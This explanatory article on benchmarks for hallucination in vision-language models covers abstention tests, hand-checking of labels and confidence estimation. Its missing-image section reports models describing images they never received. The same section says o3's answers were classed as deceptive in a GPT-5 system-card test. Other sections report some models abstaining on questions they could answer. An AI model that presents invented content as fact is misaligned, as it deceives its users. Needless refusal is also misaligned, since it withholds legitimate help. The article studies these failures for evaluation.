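Whether a model should decline all of these questions is also debatable. Most models declined fewer than 5% of the subjective ones, which make up a third of the benchmark. If the average for those was about 5%, models declined about 29% of the others. Someone who asks whether a picture evokes interconnectedness probably wants an interpretation, and giving one invents nothing about the image. Even a context-dependent question can have a useful tentative answer, for example that the elephants may have come to drink. Benchmark builders interested in hallucination should record whether the answer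 states a guess as fact, not only whether the model refused.

MoHoBench has no answerable questions, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal rate. Zhu and colleagues trained three small models to decline. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, declined 28.9% of the questions before training and between 97.5% and 99.6% afterward, depending on the training method. Its score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, fell by three points at most, so the model had not begun to refuse everything. But GPT-4o's ratings of its reasons for declining, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 7.0 to as low as 3.1. The training seems to have taught the model to refuse this style of question more than to explain what was missing. Testing it on answerable questions in the same style would show whether it can distinguish them from unanswerable ones.

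Poor image quality did not reliably make models decline more often. When Zhu and colleagues added random noise to 250 of the images, the five models they tested generally declined less often. Changing the contrast had mixed effects. The researchers suggest that a noisy picture still contains enough recognisable detail for a model to respond as though it understood the picture.

### Where the doubt comes from

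The best way to decline depends on what is wrong. If a photograph of a tin is blurred, a model should ask for another photograph. If the question is unclear, it should ask the user to rephrase it. VLM-UQBench tests whether measures of a model's uncertainty respond to these different problems. Wang and colleagues started from existing labels explaining why the ten people who answered each VizWiz question had disagreed. Three experts then selected four sets of 150 items:

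- clean items, with a usable image and a clear question
- items with a poor image, for instance one that is blurred or badly lit
- items with a vague, incoherent or subjective question
- items on which image and question don't fit together, for instance because the question could refer to several objects or the image lacks the evidence

They tested nine ways of measuring uncertainty on four models. The table gives results for one of the simplest, which uses the probability the model assigned to its whole answer. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen doubtful item gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

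| Model | Poor image | Unclear question | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| LLaVA | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The measure works well for Qwen-VL and hardly at all for LLaVA. For Kosmos-2, it tends to indicate more certainty about poor images than about clean ones. No single measure was best for every model, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

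Wang and colleagues also report F1 at the threshold that gives the best result. Labelling everything doubtful would give an F1 of 0.67, the same as always answering "yes" on POPE, and many of the published values are at or near that level.

The doubtful and clean items use different photographs and questions, so an uncertainty measure may also respond to other differences between the sets. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues compared each clean item with an edited copy of itself. On computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, blurring the picture turned right answers into wrong ones for 64.7% of Qwen-VL's attribute questions, compared with 25.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 12.7% for LLaVA. The models' uncertainty scores poorly predicted which answers had become wrong. A system that used such a score to decide when to decline would miss many of these errors.

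The 600 VizWiz items are a small set, and the researchers acknowledge that sorting them involved personal judgement. The sets are more useful for finding problems that a measure fails to detect than for ranking measures with close scores.

### When the sources contradict each other

A mismatch can also arise between several inputs. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tests models that take video, sound and text together. Each question asks for a fact about something that all three channels initially present, such as a barking dog. The researchers then replaced one, two or all three channels with material about something else. They made 4,080 items from 255 questions, eight combinations of original and replaced channels, and two sets of material (one real and one largely AI-generated). Each item has five options, one of which is to abstain.

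The table shows how often three of the ten models abstained on the AI-generated set when asked to answer directly, next to the rate that human annotators judged appropriate.

| Channels replaced | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2% | 5.5% | 20.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5% | 18.2% | 43.8% | 81.4% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 14.9% |

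All ten models abstained too rarely when all three channels were wrong and too often when two were wrong. Al Nazi and colleagues summarise the mismatch as the average gap between a model's abstention rate and the human rate across the four columns. This gap is about 16 points for Gemini 2.5, 21 for Gemini 2.0 and 22 for VideoLLaMA2. The separate rates are more informative than the average, because Gemini 2.0 and VideoLLaMA2 have similar gaps even though Gemini 2.0 often abstains when it could answer and VideoLLaMA2 almost never abstains.

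The annotators followed a rule, so the human rates may differ from what people would do spontaneously. They identified what each channel showed and chose the option with the most support, abstaining only if no option was ahead. With two channels replaced, a video of a dog might come with the sound of a bell and a text about thunder. Annotators still nearly always chose the answer about the dog, presumably because the options seldom included one that fitted the bell or the thunder. A model that abstains here because its three sources disagree is marked wrong, though abstaining could be sensible outside a multiple-choice test. The marking is less open to dispute when all three channels are replaced.

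Asking models to reason step by step brought most of them closer to the human rates overall, but not in every condition. Gemini 2.0 abstained less often both when two channels were wrong (24.2%) and when all three were (50.8%), but only the first change was an improvement.

### Replacing the image with noise

Tong and colleagues also ran HumbleBench with every image replaced by the same square of random grey dots, so "None of the above" was the only defensible answer to all 22,831 questions. The 20 open models chose it 54.1% of the time on average, and 66.5% when told to rely strictly on visual evidence.

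| Model | Rejects when the image is noise | Same, told to rely on visual evidence | Rejects when the image is real and every option is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.5% | 97.7% | 32.3% |
| Gemma-3 | 78.9% | 68.9% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 71.0% | 5.7% | 11.7% |
| InternVL3 | 37.7% | 89.2% | 22.7% |
| VILA1.5 | 12.7% | 8.5% | 13.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL nearly always detects when an image is noise, but with a real photograph it misses two thirds of the cases in which every option is wrong. Noise is easy to recognise without considering the options, so a good result on the noise test doesn't show that a model checks each option against the picture. A bad result is more informative, as with VILA1.5, which still picked the originally correct answer for 40.6% of the questions when given noise. That is about twice the rate expected from random choice among five options, and the model can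 only have got those answers from the text.

The extra instruction more than doubled InternVL3's rejections but almost eliminated DeepSeek-VL2's, so anyone who reports a noise test should give the exact prompt.

### Leaving the image out

A missing image is also a practical problem, because uploads fail and software sometimes drops attachments. A person who sees only the answer may have no way to know that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models describe missing images more than 60% of the time. They used Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, and gave the models only the text. Gemini 3 Pro answered "What is the license plate number shown?" with a specific Texas plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

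GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and every answer that did neither counted as a mirage. Under this rule, an answer that relied on general knowledge and described no picture could also count as a mirage.

Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. Adding the sentence "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", which resembles instructions in many benchmarks, raised most models' rates to between 90% and 100%. The models' chat apps detected the missing image more often than the programming interfaces that researchers use, but adding a line stating that there was one attachment made the apps behave much like the interfaces. A tester should therefore use the same prompt and the same app or interface as the eventual users.

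Developers can train models to decline questions when the image is missing. In one of the safety tests reported in GPT-5's system card, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. It classed 87% of the answers from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. The test closely resembles the newer model's training, in which OpenAI rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't complete a task, including tasks with an image or other important content removed. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable questions. The newer model declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3.

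The 9% doesn't contradict the much higher rates on Phantom-0, because the questions and the judging rules were different.

A blank or missing image is also the easiest case for a model to learn to decline. When Ahmed and colleagues trained models to do this, the models stopped describing blank images entirely. The remaining errors came from mismatched images of the right type, such as a different patient's scan. A demanding test should include mismatched images like these, as well as the correct images to count needless refusals.

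It is harder to tell whether a model used an image that it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image to label those that may not depend on it, then looks for signs of the same behaviour in the model's internal calculations. The paper acknowledges that the label is only a proxy. A model asked the colour of a banana will answer "yellow" whether it reads the colour from the photograph or assumes it, so matching answers don't prove that it ignored the image.

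### Using missing images to check other questions

Many builders run the no-image test on ordinary questions by telling the model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this underestimates how many questions a model can answer from the words alone. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when told to guess than when it received the same questions with no mention of the missing image. They suggest that when a model behaves as though it had an image, it uses patterns in the questions that it ignores when openly guessing. It is safer to run the test by leaving out the image and changing nothing else.

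A proposed procedure called B-Clean removes every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. In a comparison of three models, it removed 74–77% of the questions from each of three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of them.

Much of that removal could be due to chance. MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, has five options per question. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be correct on 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would discard them all. The remaining questions are those that all three models got wrong from the text alone, so a model that still relies on the text will do especially badly on them. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from chance. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating such scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores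 of models that weren't used in the cleaning. Benchmark builders can avoid the problem by keeping all the questions and reporting accuracy both with and without the image.

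## Checking the items by hand

All the scores described so far depend on the recorded answers being right. If the labels wrongly put a cup on the café table, a model that correctly says there is no cup loses a point, and a model that says there is one gains a point. Some benchmark builders have people check every question against its image before release, while others rely on the labels from an existing dataset without this check.

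### A review procedure

A sound review can follow these steps:

1. The reviewers write down definitions for the borderline cases they expect, such as whether a toy car counts as a car.
2. At least two people answer each question separately. They see the image and the question, but not the recorded answer or any model's answer.
3. They compare their answers with the recorded one and check the question itself. It should be clear and have exactly one correct answer, and the image should contain what is needed to answer it (unless the question tests outside knowledge or abstention).
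4. They keep the item if everything matches. If they agree on a different answer, they correct the label. If they can't agree, they mark the item as ambiguous and leave it out of the main score.
5. Other people answer a random sample of the finished items, again without seeing the labels. The builder publishes their agreement, the error rate and a list of changes.

Answering blind takes longer than approving an existing answer, but it avoids a bias towards agreement. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured this bias while relabelling MSCOCO and three other image collections. They asked people to classify outlined objects, sometimes suggesting a class and sometimes not. For kitchen objects in MSCOCO, the suggestion raised the share of people choosing that class by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The increase was 4.5 points for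 animals and zero for street scenes in the KITTI collection. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) notes that reviewing can be almost as tedious as labelling and that people avoid the effort when they can, which makes a suggested answer tempting to approve. The builders of WorldVQA included a blind check for each question.

### How HumbleBench's reviewers filtered its questions

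GPT-4-Turbo wrote 41,843 candidate questions for HumbleBench, and four members of the research team checked them against the images. They deleted 45.44% and corrected the answer to another 10.82%. People removed a similar share of R-Bench's machine-written questions.

| | Objects | Attributes | Relations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 12,216 | 14,507 | 15,120 | 41,843 |
| Kept unchanged | 41.5% | 46.4% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
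| Answer corrected | 17.7% | 9.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Deleted | 40.9% | 44.3% | 50.2% | 45.4% |

The reviewers checked that each question was clear, that the thing it asked about was visible, that one of the five options was right, and that the other four were plausible but definitely wrong. For relations, they also checked the direction, such as whether a cake was in front of a cup or behind it. They deleted any question whose answer they could not confirm from the image.

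Tong and colleagues give examples of the questions they removed. One asked what accessory "the woman eating a hot dog" was wearing, but nobody in the market scene was eating. Another listed "red" as the colour of grey benches with red frames. A third asked about a laptop that was both silver and white, so two options were defensible.

One in five of the 22,831 remaining questions had a wrong answer before the review. Many were counting questions, for which the reviewers corrected 22% of the candidates. In other cases, GPT-4-Turbo had answered "None of the above" although one of the concrete options was right. This error accounts for 56% of the corrections to attribute questions, 19% for object questions and 27% for relation questions, or roughly 1,400 questions in all. "None of the above" is the correct answer to only about 3,300 questions in the finished benchmark, so without the review,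 the measured rate at which models correctly choose it would have been unreliable.

However, the reviewers saw the answer GPT-4-Turbo had proposed and chose whether to approve, correct or delete it, so the bias that Penquitt and colleagues measured may have led them to approve some wrong answers.

### Measuring agreement

If people who work separately often choose different answers, either the questions are unclear or the people can't answer them reliably. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, compares how often people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

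κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of people who chose the same option, averaged over the questions. If three of five people answer "umbrella" and two answer "None of the above", four of the ten possible pairs agree, so the share for this question is 0.4. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, found by squaring each option's share of all answers and adding the results. Kappa is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

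In HumbleBench's comparison of people with models, five people answered the same 50 questions, with a kappa of 0.454. The published results suggest that these people chose "None of the above" about 40% of the time. If they spread their other answers evenly over the four remaining options, the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.4² + 4 × 0.15² = 0.25. The observed agreement, P, would then be 0.25 + 0.454 × 0.75, or about 0.59, meaning that two people gave the same answer to roughly six questions in ten on average.

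Tong and colleagues call this agreement moderate. It is rather low for questions that should have one clear answer, but half of the 50 questions came from the stress test, and those may be harder to agree on.

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose two reviewers agree on 95% of a set of yes/no labels, and each answers "no" 95% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is only 0.47, about the same as HumbleBench's. A builder should report the plain percentage of agreement next to kappa.

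The other 25 shared questions were ordinary HumbleBench items. The majority answer matched the label on 21 of them and contradicted it on one, and no option had a majority on the other three. One contradiction in 25 is 4%, but with so few questions the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 20%. Estimating an error rate of around 5% to within two percentage points would take about 450 randomly chosen items.

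### What happens to unchecked labels

POPE takes its answers directly from MSCOCO's labels. To find out how many are wrong, Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel all 500 images. The two agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. The corrected version is called RePOPE.

| Original label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (shared by all three sets) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
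| "No", random set | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular set | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial set | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all sets | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels come from lookalikes. The original workers labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley on a plate as broccoli, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. Wrong "no" labels usually involve something easy to overlook, such as people behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player, or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions. MSCOCO's labels are inconsistent about whether a teddy bear counts as a bear, a motorcycle as a bicycle with a motor, and an airport vehicle as a car.

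The imbalance fits MSCOCO's rule of accepting an object if any one of eight workers marked it, which makes false marks more likely than omissions. "No" labels are less reliable in the popular and adversarial sets, which ask about objects that are common or often appear with the others in the picture. Choosing such objects makes the questions harder, but it also makes the objects more likely to be in the picture despite the "no" label.

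Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, checked the 340 POPE questions, out of 9,000, on which at least 27 of 30 models contradicted the label. Claude Opus 5.5 examined the images without seeing the labels or the models' answers, and judged 296 of the labels wrong. A person, also blind, checked a few of these and confirmed the error in all eight cases that could be decided.

They also had Claude check a random sample from POPE and some similar test sets, and 5 of 92 labels (5.4%) were wrong. At that rate, the other 8,660 questions would add about 470 errors, for an estimated total of 8.5%. By RePOPE's figures, 5.5% of labels are wrong, or 14.6% including ambiguous ones, so the two results are roughly consistent.

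On this estimate, about 60% of POPE's wrong labels are on questions where fewer than 27 of the 30 models contradicted the label. The share is uncertain because it is based on only five errors, but it shows that correcting only the items where nearly all models disagree with the label could miss many errors. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark about long documents, has a similar limitation. Its corrections come from questions where one system confidently gave an answer that the original key marked wrong. According to the paper, the overall error rate is still unknown, and finding it would take a random audit.

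### Why false positives doubled

For RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous questions. This left the random set with 1,159 "yes" and 1,615 "no" questions, instead of 1,500 of each. The models' error counts changed considerably, even though their answers stayed the same.

| Random set | False positives, POPE | False positives, RePOPE | Missed objects, POPE | Missed objects, RePOPE |
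|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-8B | 22 | 45 | 210 | 50 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 60 | 111 | 98 | 9 |

About 140 questions (9.3% of 1,500) changed from "yes" to "no". Ovis2-8B had answered "yes" to at least 23 of them (45 minus 22), and InternVL2.5-26B to at least 51. POPE had counted these answers as correct, and RePOPE counts them as hallucinations. Changes to the random set's "no" labels did little to offset this, because only about five became "yes" and about 20 were dropped.

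On the adversarial set, the relabelling removed about 140 of the original "no" questions because the object was present or the case was ambiguous. Models had often answered "yes" to these questions, so Ovis2-8B's false positives fell from 132 to 114, even though the relabelling also added new "no" questions.

The count of missed objects changed even more. At least 160 of Ovis2-8B's 210 apparent misses were on questions where the object was absent or its presence was debatable.

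These changes are larger than the sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of questions. For a rate p measured on n questions, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Ovis2-8B originally had 22 false positives in 1,500 questions, a rate of 1.5% with a margin of about 0.6 percentage points. With corrected labels, it had 45 in 1,615, or 2.8%, which is well outside that range. Doubling the number of questions would have reduced the margin to about 0.4 points but would not have fixed the label errors.

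Wrong labels also make a model look overconfident. A model that read every picture correctly, with a confidence of 1.0 each time, would be perfectly calibrated. But if 5.5% of the labels were wrong, its measured accuracy would be 94.5% and its confidence would appear 5.5 points too high.

### Effects on rankings

Neuhaus and Hein compared 17 models on both sets of labels. The table gives the ranks of six of them by F1, averaged over POPE's three sets.

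| Model | POPE rank | POPE F1 | RePOPE rank | RePOPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 90.1 | 10 | 91.3 |
| Ovis2-8B | 2 | 90.0 | 3 | 94.1 |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 89.9 | 1 | 94.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 7 | 89.3 | 16 | 89.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 88.7 | 2 | 94.1 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 87.4 | 4 | 92.9 |

InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth because it tends to answer "yes", and the original labels counted that as correct in cases where the object was absent. It answered "yes" to 54% of POPE's questions, compared with 44% for InternVL2.5-78B. The original labels also counted many of InternVL2.5-78B's correct "no" answers as wrong.

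The original order of the top three models meant little, because only 0.2 points separated first place from third and the sampling margin is about one point at around 90% accuracy on 3,000 questions. On the corrected labels, Ovis2-4B leads InternVL2.5-26B by 2.9 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 0.1-point lead over InternVL2.5-78B is too small to matter.

The ranking by false positives was much more stable than the ranking by F1, so the choice of labels matters less to someone who mainly wants to avoid invented objects. PaliGemma2-3B had the fewest false positives on average with both sets of labels.

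F1 scores on POPE and RePOPE are not directly comparable. Only 43% of RePOPE's questions have "yes" as the correct answer, so a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of about 60 on RePOPE, compared with 66.7 on POPE.

Label errors don't always change rankings this much. Penquitt and colleagues added many missing objects to MSCOCO's labels, and the ranking of object detectors stayed largely the same. POPE's rankings may be more sensitive because most of its label errors affect one of the two answers, and models differ in how readily they give that answer.

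### Hard questions collect wrong labels

Benchmark builders who keep only the questions that models fail, as in DASH-B, need to review them more carefully than other builders do. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, then used the new labels to measure how often this kind of filtering selects mislabelled images. By Guo's count, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the images that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

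As with WorldVQA's hard questions, the filter can't separate hard items from mislabelled ones. A stricter filter removes most of the correctly labelled images, because the models solve them, and leaves the mislabelled ones.

Guo found a similar pattern in VQA v2, which has ten human answers to each question about an image. For 19% of the questions, fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer. Among questions that six multimodal models all failed, that share was 66%. Such questions are poor tests of whether a model hallucinates, even though the disagreement doesn't prove that the official answer is wrong.

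Reviewing the items by hand after filtering may remove many of the label errors that filtering collects. For ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs that fooled a classifier, people reviewed the filtered images and selected clear pictures of single objects. In Guo's study, one person labelled a sample blind, and 10% of the 140 images that could be decided had wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The review may not fully explain this result, because ImageNet-A's filter also let the classifier choose among only 200 classes, which collects fewer label errors in Guo's simulations.

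### What a review can't fix

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. One ImageNet photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" actually shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks nearly the same to non-experts. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the corrected label by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Adding more reviewers who couldn't tell the two snakes apart would probably not have helped. The project's seven annotators also shared a European background, and the paper mentions the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world, as unfamiliar to them.

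HumbleBench's four reviewers came from the team that built it. People who know what a question is meant to test may overlook another reasonable reading of it. Having outsiders answer a sample blind helps reveal such oversights, though the outsiders may share other assumptions with the reviewers.

Annotators need a definition to decide whether a teddy bear counts as a bear, however closely they look at the picture. Volkov and colleagues expected to settle their definitions in advance, but they kept finding unclear cases, such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun. They revised the definitions as they worked, added a tag for toys and drawings, and then started a second pass over images they had already labelled. A shared definition makes labels consistent, but a bad one affects every image of that class.

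Benchmark builders can drop ambiguous questions, as Neuhaus and Hein did, or record how annotators disagree. Penquitt and colleagues asked at least 11 people about each object and stored the share who chose each class. If 60% call an airport vehicle a car, the benchmark can treat a confidence of about 0.6 as reasonable instead of marking the answer right or wrong. This method is expensive, and it handles disagreements about names better than objects that people overlook. In a sample of MSCOCO images, the new labels still missed about 6% of the visible objects, compared with 13% for the original labels.

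Using models as reviewers is cheaper, but they can make the same mistakes as the models being tested. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check ImageNet-A and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. The human annotator found 14 wrong labels in the sample, and the two models together caught one of them. They found about two thirds of the errors in some other image sets, so a benchmark builder can't assume that a model will be as accurate on one set as on another.

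Volkov and colleagues warn that a benchmark labelled by the models it evaluates may measure agreement with those models instead of ability. If the reviewing model and the tested model both mistake parsley for broccoli, the wrong label stays in the benchmark and the tested model is marked correct for repeating it.

Models are still useful for finding items that people should recheck. In an earlier study by the same group, annotators reconsidered a set of difficult images on which GPT-4o's answers had differed from theirs. They accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time and kept their own the rest of the time, so a person should make the final decision.

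## Obtaining a confidence figure from a model

Besides reading token probabilities or asking the model for a number, a tester can infer its confidence from how it behaves when it answers again or loses part of the picture. Suppose a model sees the café photograph and has to say what is on the table: (A) a cup, (B) a book, (C) a vase or (D) nothing. The table is bare, but the model answers A. These invented figures show how far the methods might disagree:

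| Method | Confidence in "a cup" |
|---|---|
| Probability of the letter A among the four options | 0.70 |
| Number the model states | 0.95 |
| Probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | 0.45 |
| Share of ten repeated answers that mean "a cup" | 0.60 |

Someone who accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would accept this wrong answer based on the stated confidence but reject it based on any of the other figures.

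### Token probability

For a multiple-choice question, the tester tells the model to reply with one letter and reads the probability of each letter as the first token of the reply. Suppose these are 0.63 for A, 0.03 for B, 0.06 for C and 0.18 for D. They add up to 0.90 because the remaining 0.10 is spread over other tokens, such as "The". Dividing A's probability by the total gives a confidence in A of 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70.

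The division can hide a low total probability for the letters. Probabilities a tenth as large would also give 0.70, even though the model would then be 91% likely to write something other than a letter. The total is therefore worth recording along with the result.

Many commercial models don't expose these probabilities. Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) had to leave Claude and Gemini out of *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* for this reason, and the only commercial models they tested were GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. The probabilities may also be misleading for models that reason in writing before they answer. The reasoning has usually settled the choice by the time the model writes its answer letter, so the letter's probability can be close to 1 even if the reasoning was shaky.

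No single token represents a longer answer. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible next tokens and is zero when one token has all of it. The paper takes either the average entropy over the answer or the highest entropy at any token.

The result depends heavily on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them all to add up to 1. In the café example, A is 3.5 times as likely as D at a temperature of 1. At 0.1 it is 3.5¹⁰, or about 276,000, times as likely, which makes the model look certain.

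Seifi's team generated answers at a temperature of 0.1, a common choice because it makes answers more repeatable. They measured discrimination as the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For short answers, the highest entropy of any token in the answer scored 0.62 at this temperature. The same measure scored 0.75 when they ran the model again at a temperature of 1 just to measure entropy.

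### Stated confidence

Any model that can follow instructions can give a confidence figure, and asking for it in the same reply as the answer takes almost no extra computation. Seifi and colleagues asked for an answer and one number from 0 to 100. Dang and colleagues asked for a number for every option and did not require the numbers to add up to 100, so a model could rate two options as likely or all of them as unlikely. Asking for the figure in a second turn requires another call, but the request can't affect the original answer.

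The main weakness is that models tend to give the same high confidence figure. In Seifi's study, 80.7% of the readable figures were at the maximum, although the models were right only 61% of the time on average.

A method called P(true) avoids this by combining the two approaches. The tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of "true". This gives a finer scale than the stated number but requires access to token probabilities. It also worked better for larger models, with discrimination averaging 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters and 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion. The semantic and token-entropy methods improved little or not at all with size.

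### Token probability against stated confidence

Dang's team compared the two figures for seven models on six multiple-choice datasets. The table shows results for two of the models on three of the datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Calibration error, token | Calibration error, stated | Discrimination, token | Discrimination, stated |
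|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 7.6 | 6.0 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 28.4 | 21.7 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, ConBench | 12.3 | 8.4 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 4.4 | 37.6 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMStar | 12.3 | 29.3 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ConBench | 9.3 | 38.7 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

On these three datasets, token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did for all seven models. GPT-4o's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy, though, so the better method depends on whether the user needs to rank answers or to know how often they are right. But on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult college-level questions, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better for at least four of the five open models.

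Some of the results probably reflect the scoring more than the models. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, Dang and colleagues reported a calibration error of 54.9 points for GPT-4o's token probabilities. Their other figures imply an accuracy of about 21% for GPT-4o and 28% for GPT-4o mini, close to random guessing among four options, whereas Azad and colleagues measured 68.2% for GPT-4o mini on the same dataset. Dang and colleagues attribute the calibration error to the complexity of the task, but a mismatch between the option labels and the recorded answers seems a likelier cause.

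Dang's team also calculated a single calibrated confidence from the two figures, the agreement between them, and two measures of how concentrated the probabilities were. Fitting the weights requires labelled questions, and a final step shifts the average confidence to match the average accuracy. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, the combined figure was much better than the stated number at predicting overall accuracy but worse at finding mistakes. Calibration error fell from 41.9 points to 2.4, and discrimination fell from 0.70 to 0.60.

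### Missing numbers and coarse scales

A model sometimes gives no confidence number, or gives one that the scoring program can't read. Seifi's team found this in 9.6% of replies on average, and in up to 25.9% for one model. They counted such replies as completely uncertain, equivalent to a confidence of 0, while Dang's team assigned them a confidence of 50.

The confidence value filled in for replies that lack one can matter more than the differences between models. Suppose 25.9% of replies lack a number and 61% of those answers are right. Filling in 50% leaves a gap of 11 points between confidence and accuracy on these answers, which adds about 3 points to the calibration error if few other answers have the same confidence. Filling in 0% leaves a gap of 61 points and adds about 16.

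Filling in 50 for missing confidence figures may explain Qwen2.5-VL-7B's poor results in the table. Dang's team describe the model as severely overconfident on MMBench, but their figures imply that it answered about 88% of the questions correctly. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 12 of the 37.6 points of calibration error. The rest must come from confidence that was too low, as would happen if many correct replies lacked a number and were assigned 50. A tester should report how many numbers were missing and give the scores with and without those replies.

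Other testers ask the model for a word instead of a number. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, asked models to rate their confidence as low, medium or high on questions that combined text, sound and pictures or video. They also damaged all three inputs, for instance by dropping words, adding visual noise and muting part of the sound. With this damage, the average calibration error of four models rose from 5.8 to 10.5 points, and the share of wrong answers rated "high" rose from 17.1% to 31.5%.

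The second result is easier to interpret, because calibration error depends on the number chosen to stand for each word. If 75% of the answers rated "high" are right, the gap is 5 points when "high" means 0.8 and 15 points when it means 0.9. Kang and colleagues treat both measures as approximate for models that don't expose token probabilities.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model doesn't know the answer, it may give a different one each time. To measure this, the tester asks the same question several times at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. Suppose the model in the café example gives these ten answers when it has no options to choose from:

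- "a cup" (three times), "one cup" (twice) and "there's a cup on it" (once)
- "nothing" (twice) and "it's empty" (once)
- "a vase" (once)

The most common wording appears only three times, but six answers mean the same thing. The tester therefore groups answers by meaning, usually with a second language model that judges whether each of two answers implies the other. The share of the largest group, 0.6 here, can serve as the confidence. Semantic entropy uses all the groups:

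Semantic entropy = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each group

The entropy is about 0.90 for shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings.

Strict grouping can exaggerate disagreement. "A coffee cup" implies "a cup" but not the other way round, so the two end up in separate groups. A variant called kernel language entropy treats such pairs as partly similar. On short open answers in Seifi's study, it raised discrimination from 0.71 to 0.81.

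These methods work with any model that returns text, but they need many model calls. Drawing ten samples in addition to the original answer takes 11 runs of the model, and grouping them can take another 90 calls to the judging model. The methods also give little information when there are only a few possible answers. On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice set with two to four options, ten samples fell into 1.4 groups on average.

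The more serious limitation for a hallucination benchmark is that a model can be consistently wrong. If cups are so common on café tables that the model reports one every time, all ten answers agree and the confidence is 1.0, even when the image shows no cup.

### Removing the relevant part of the picture

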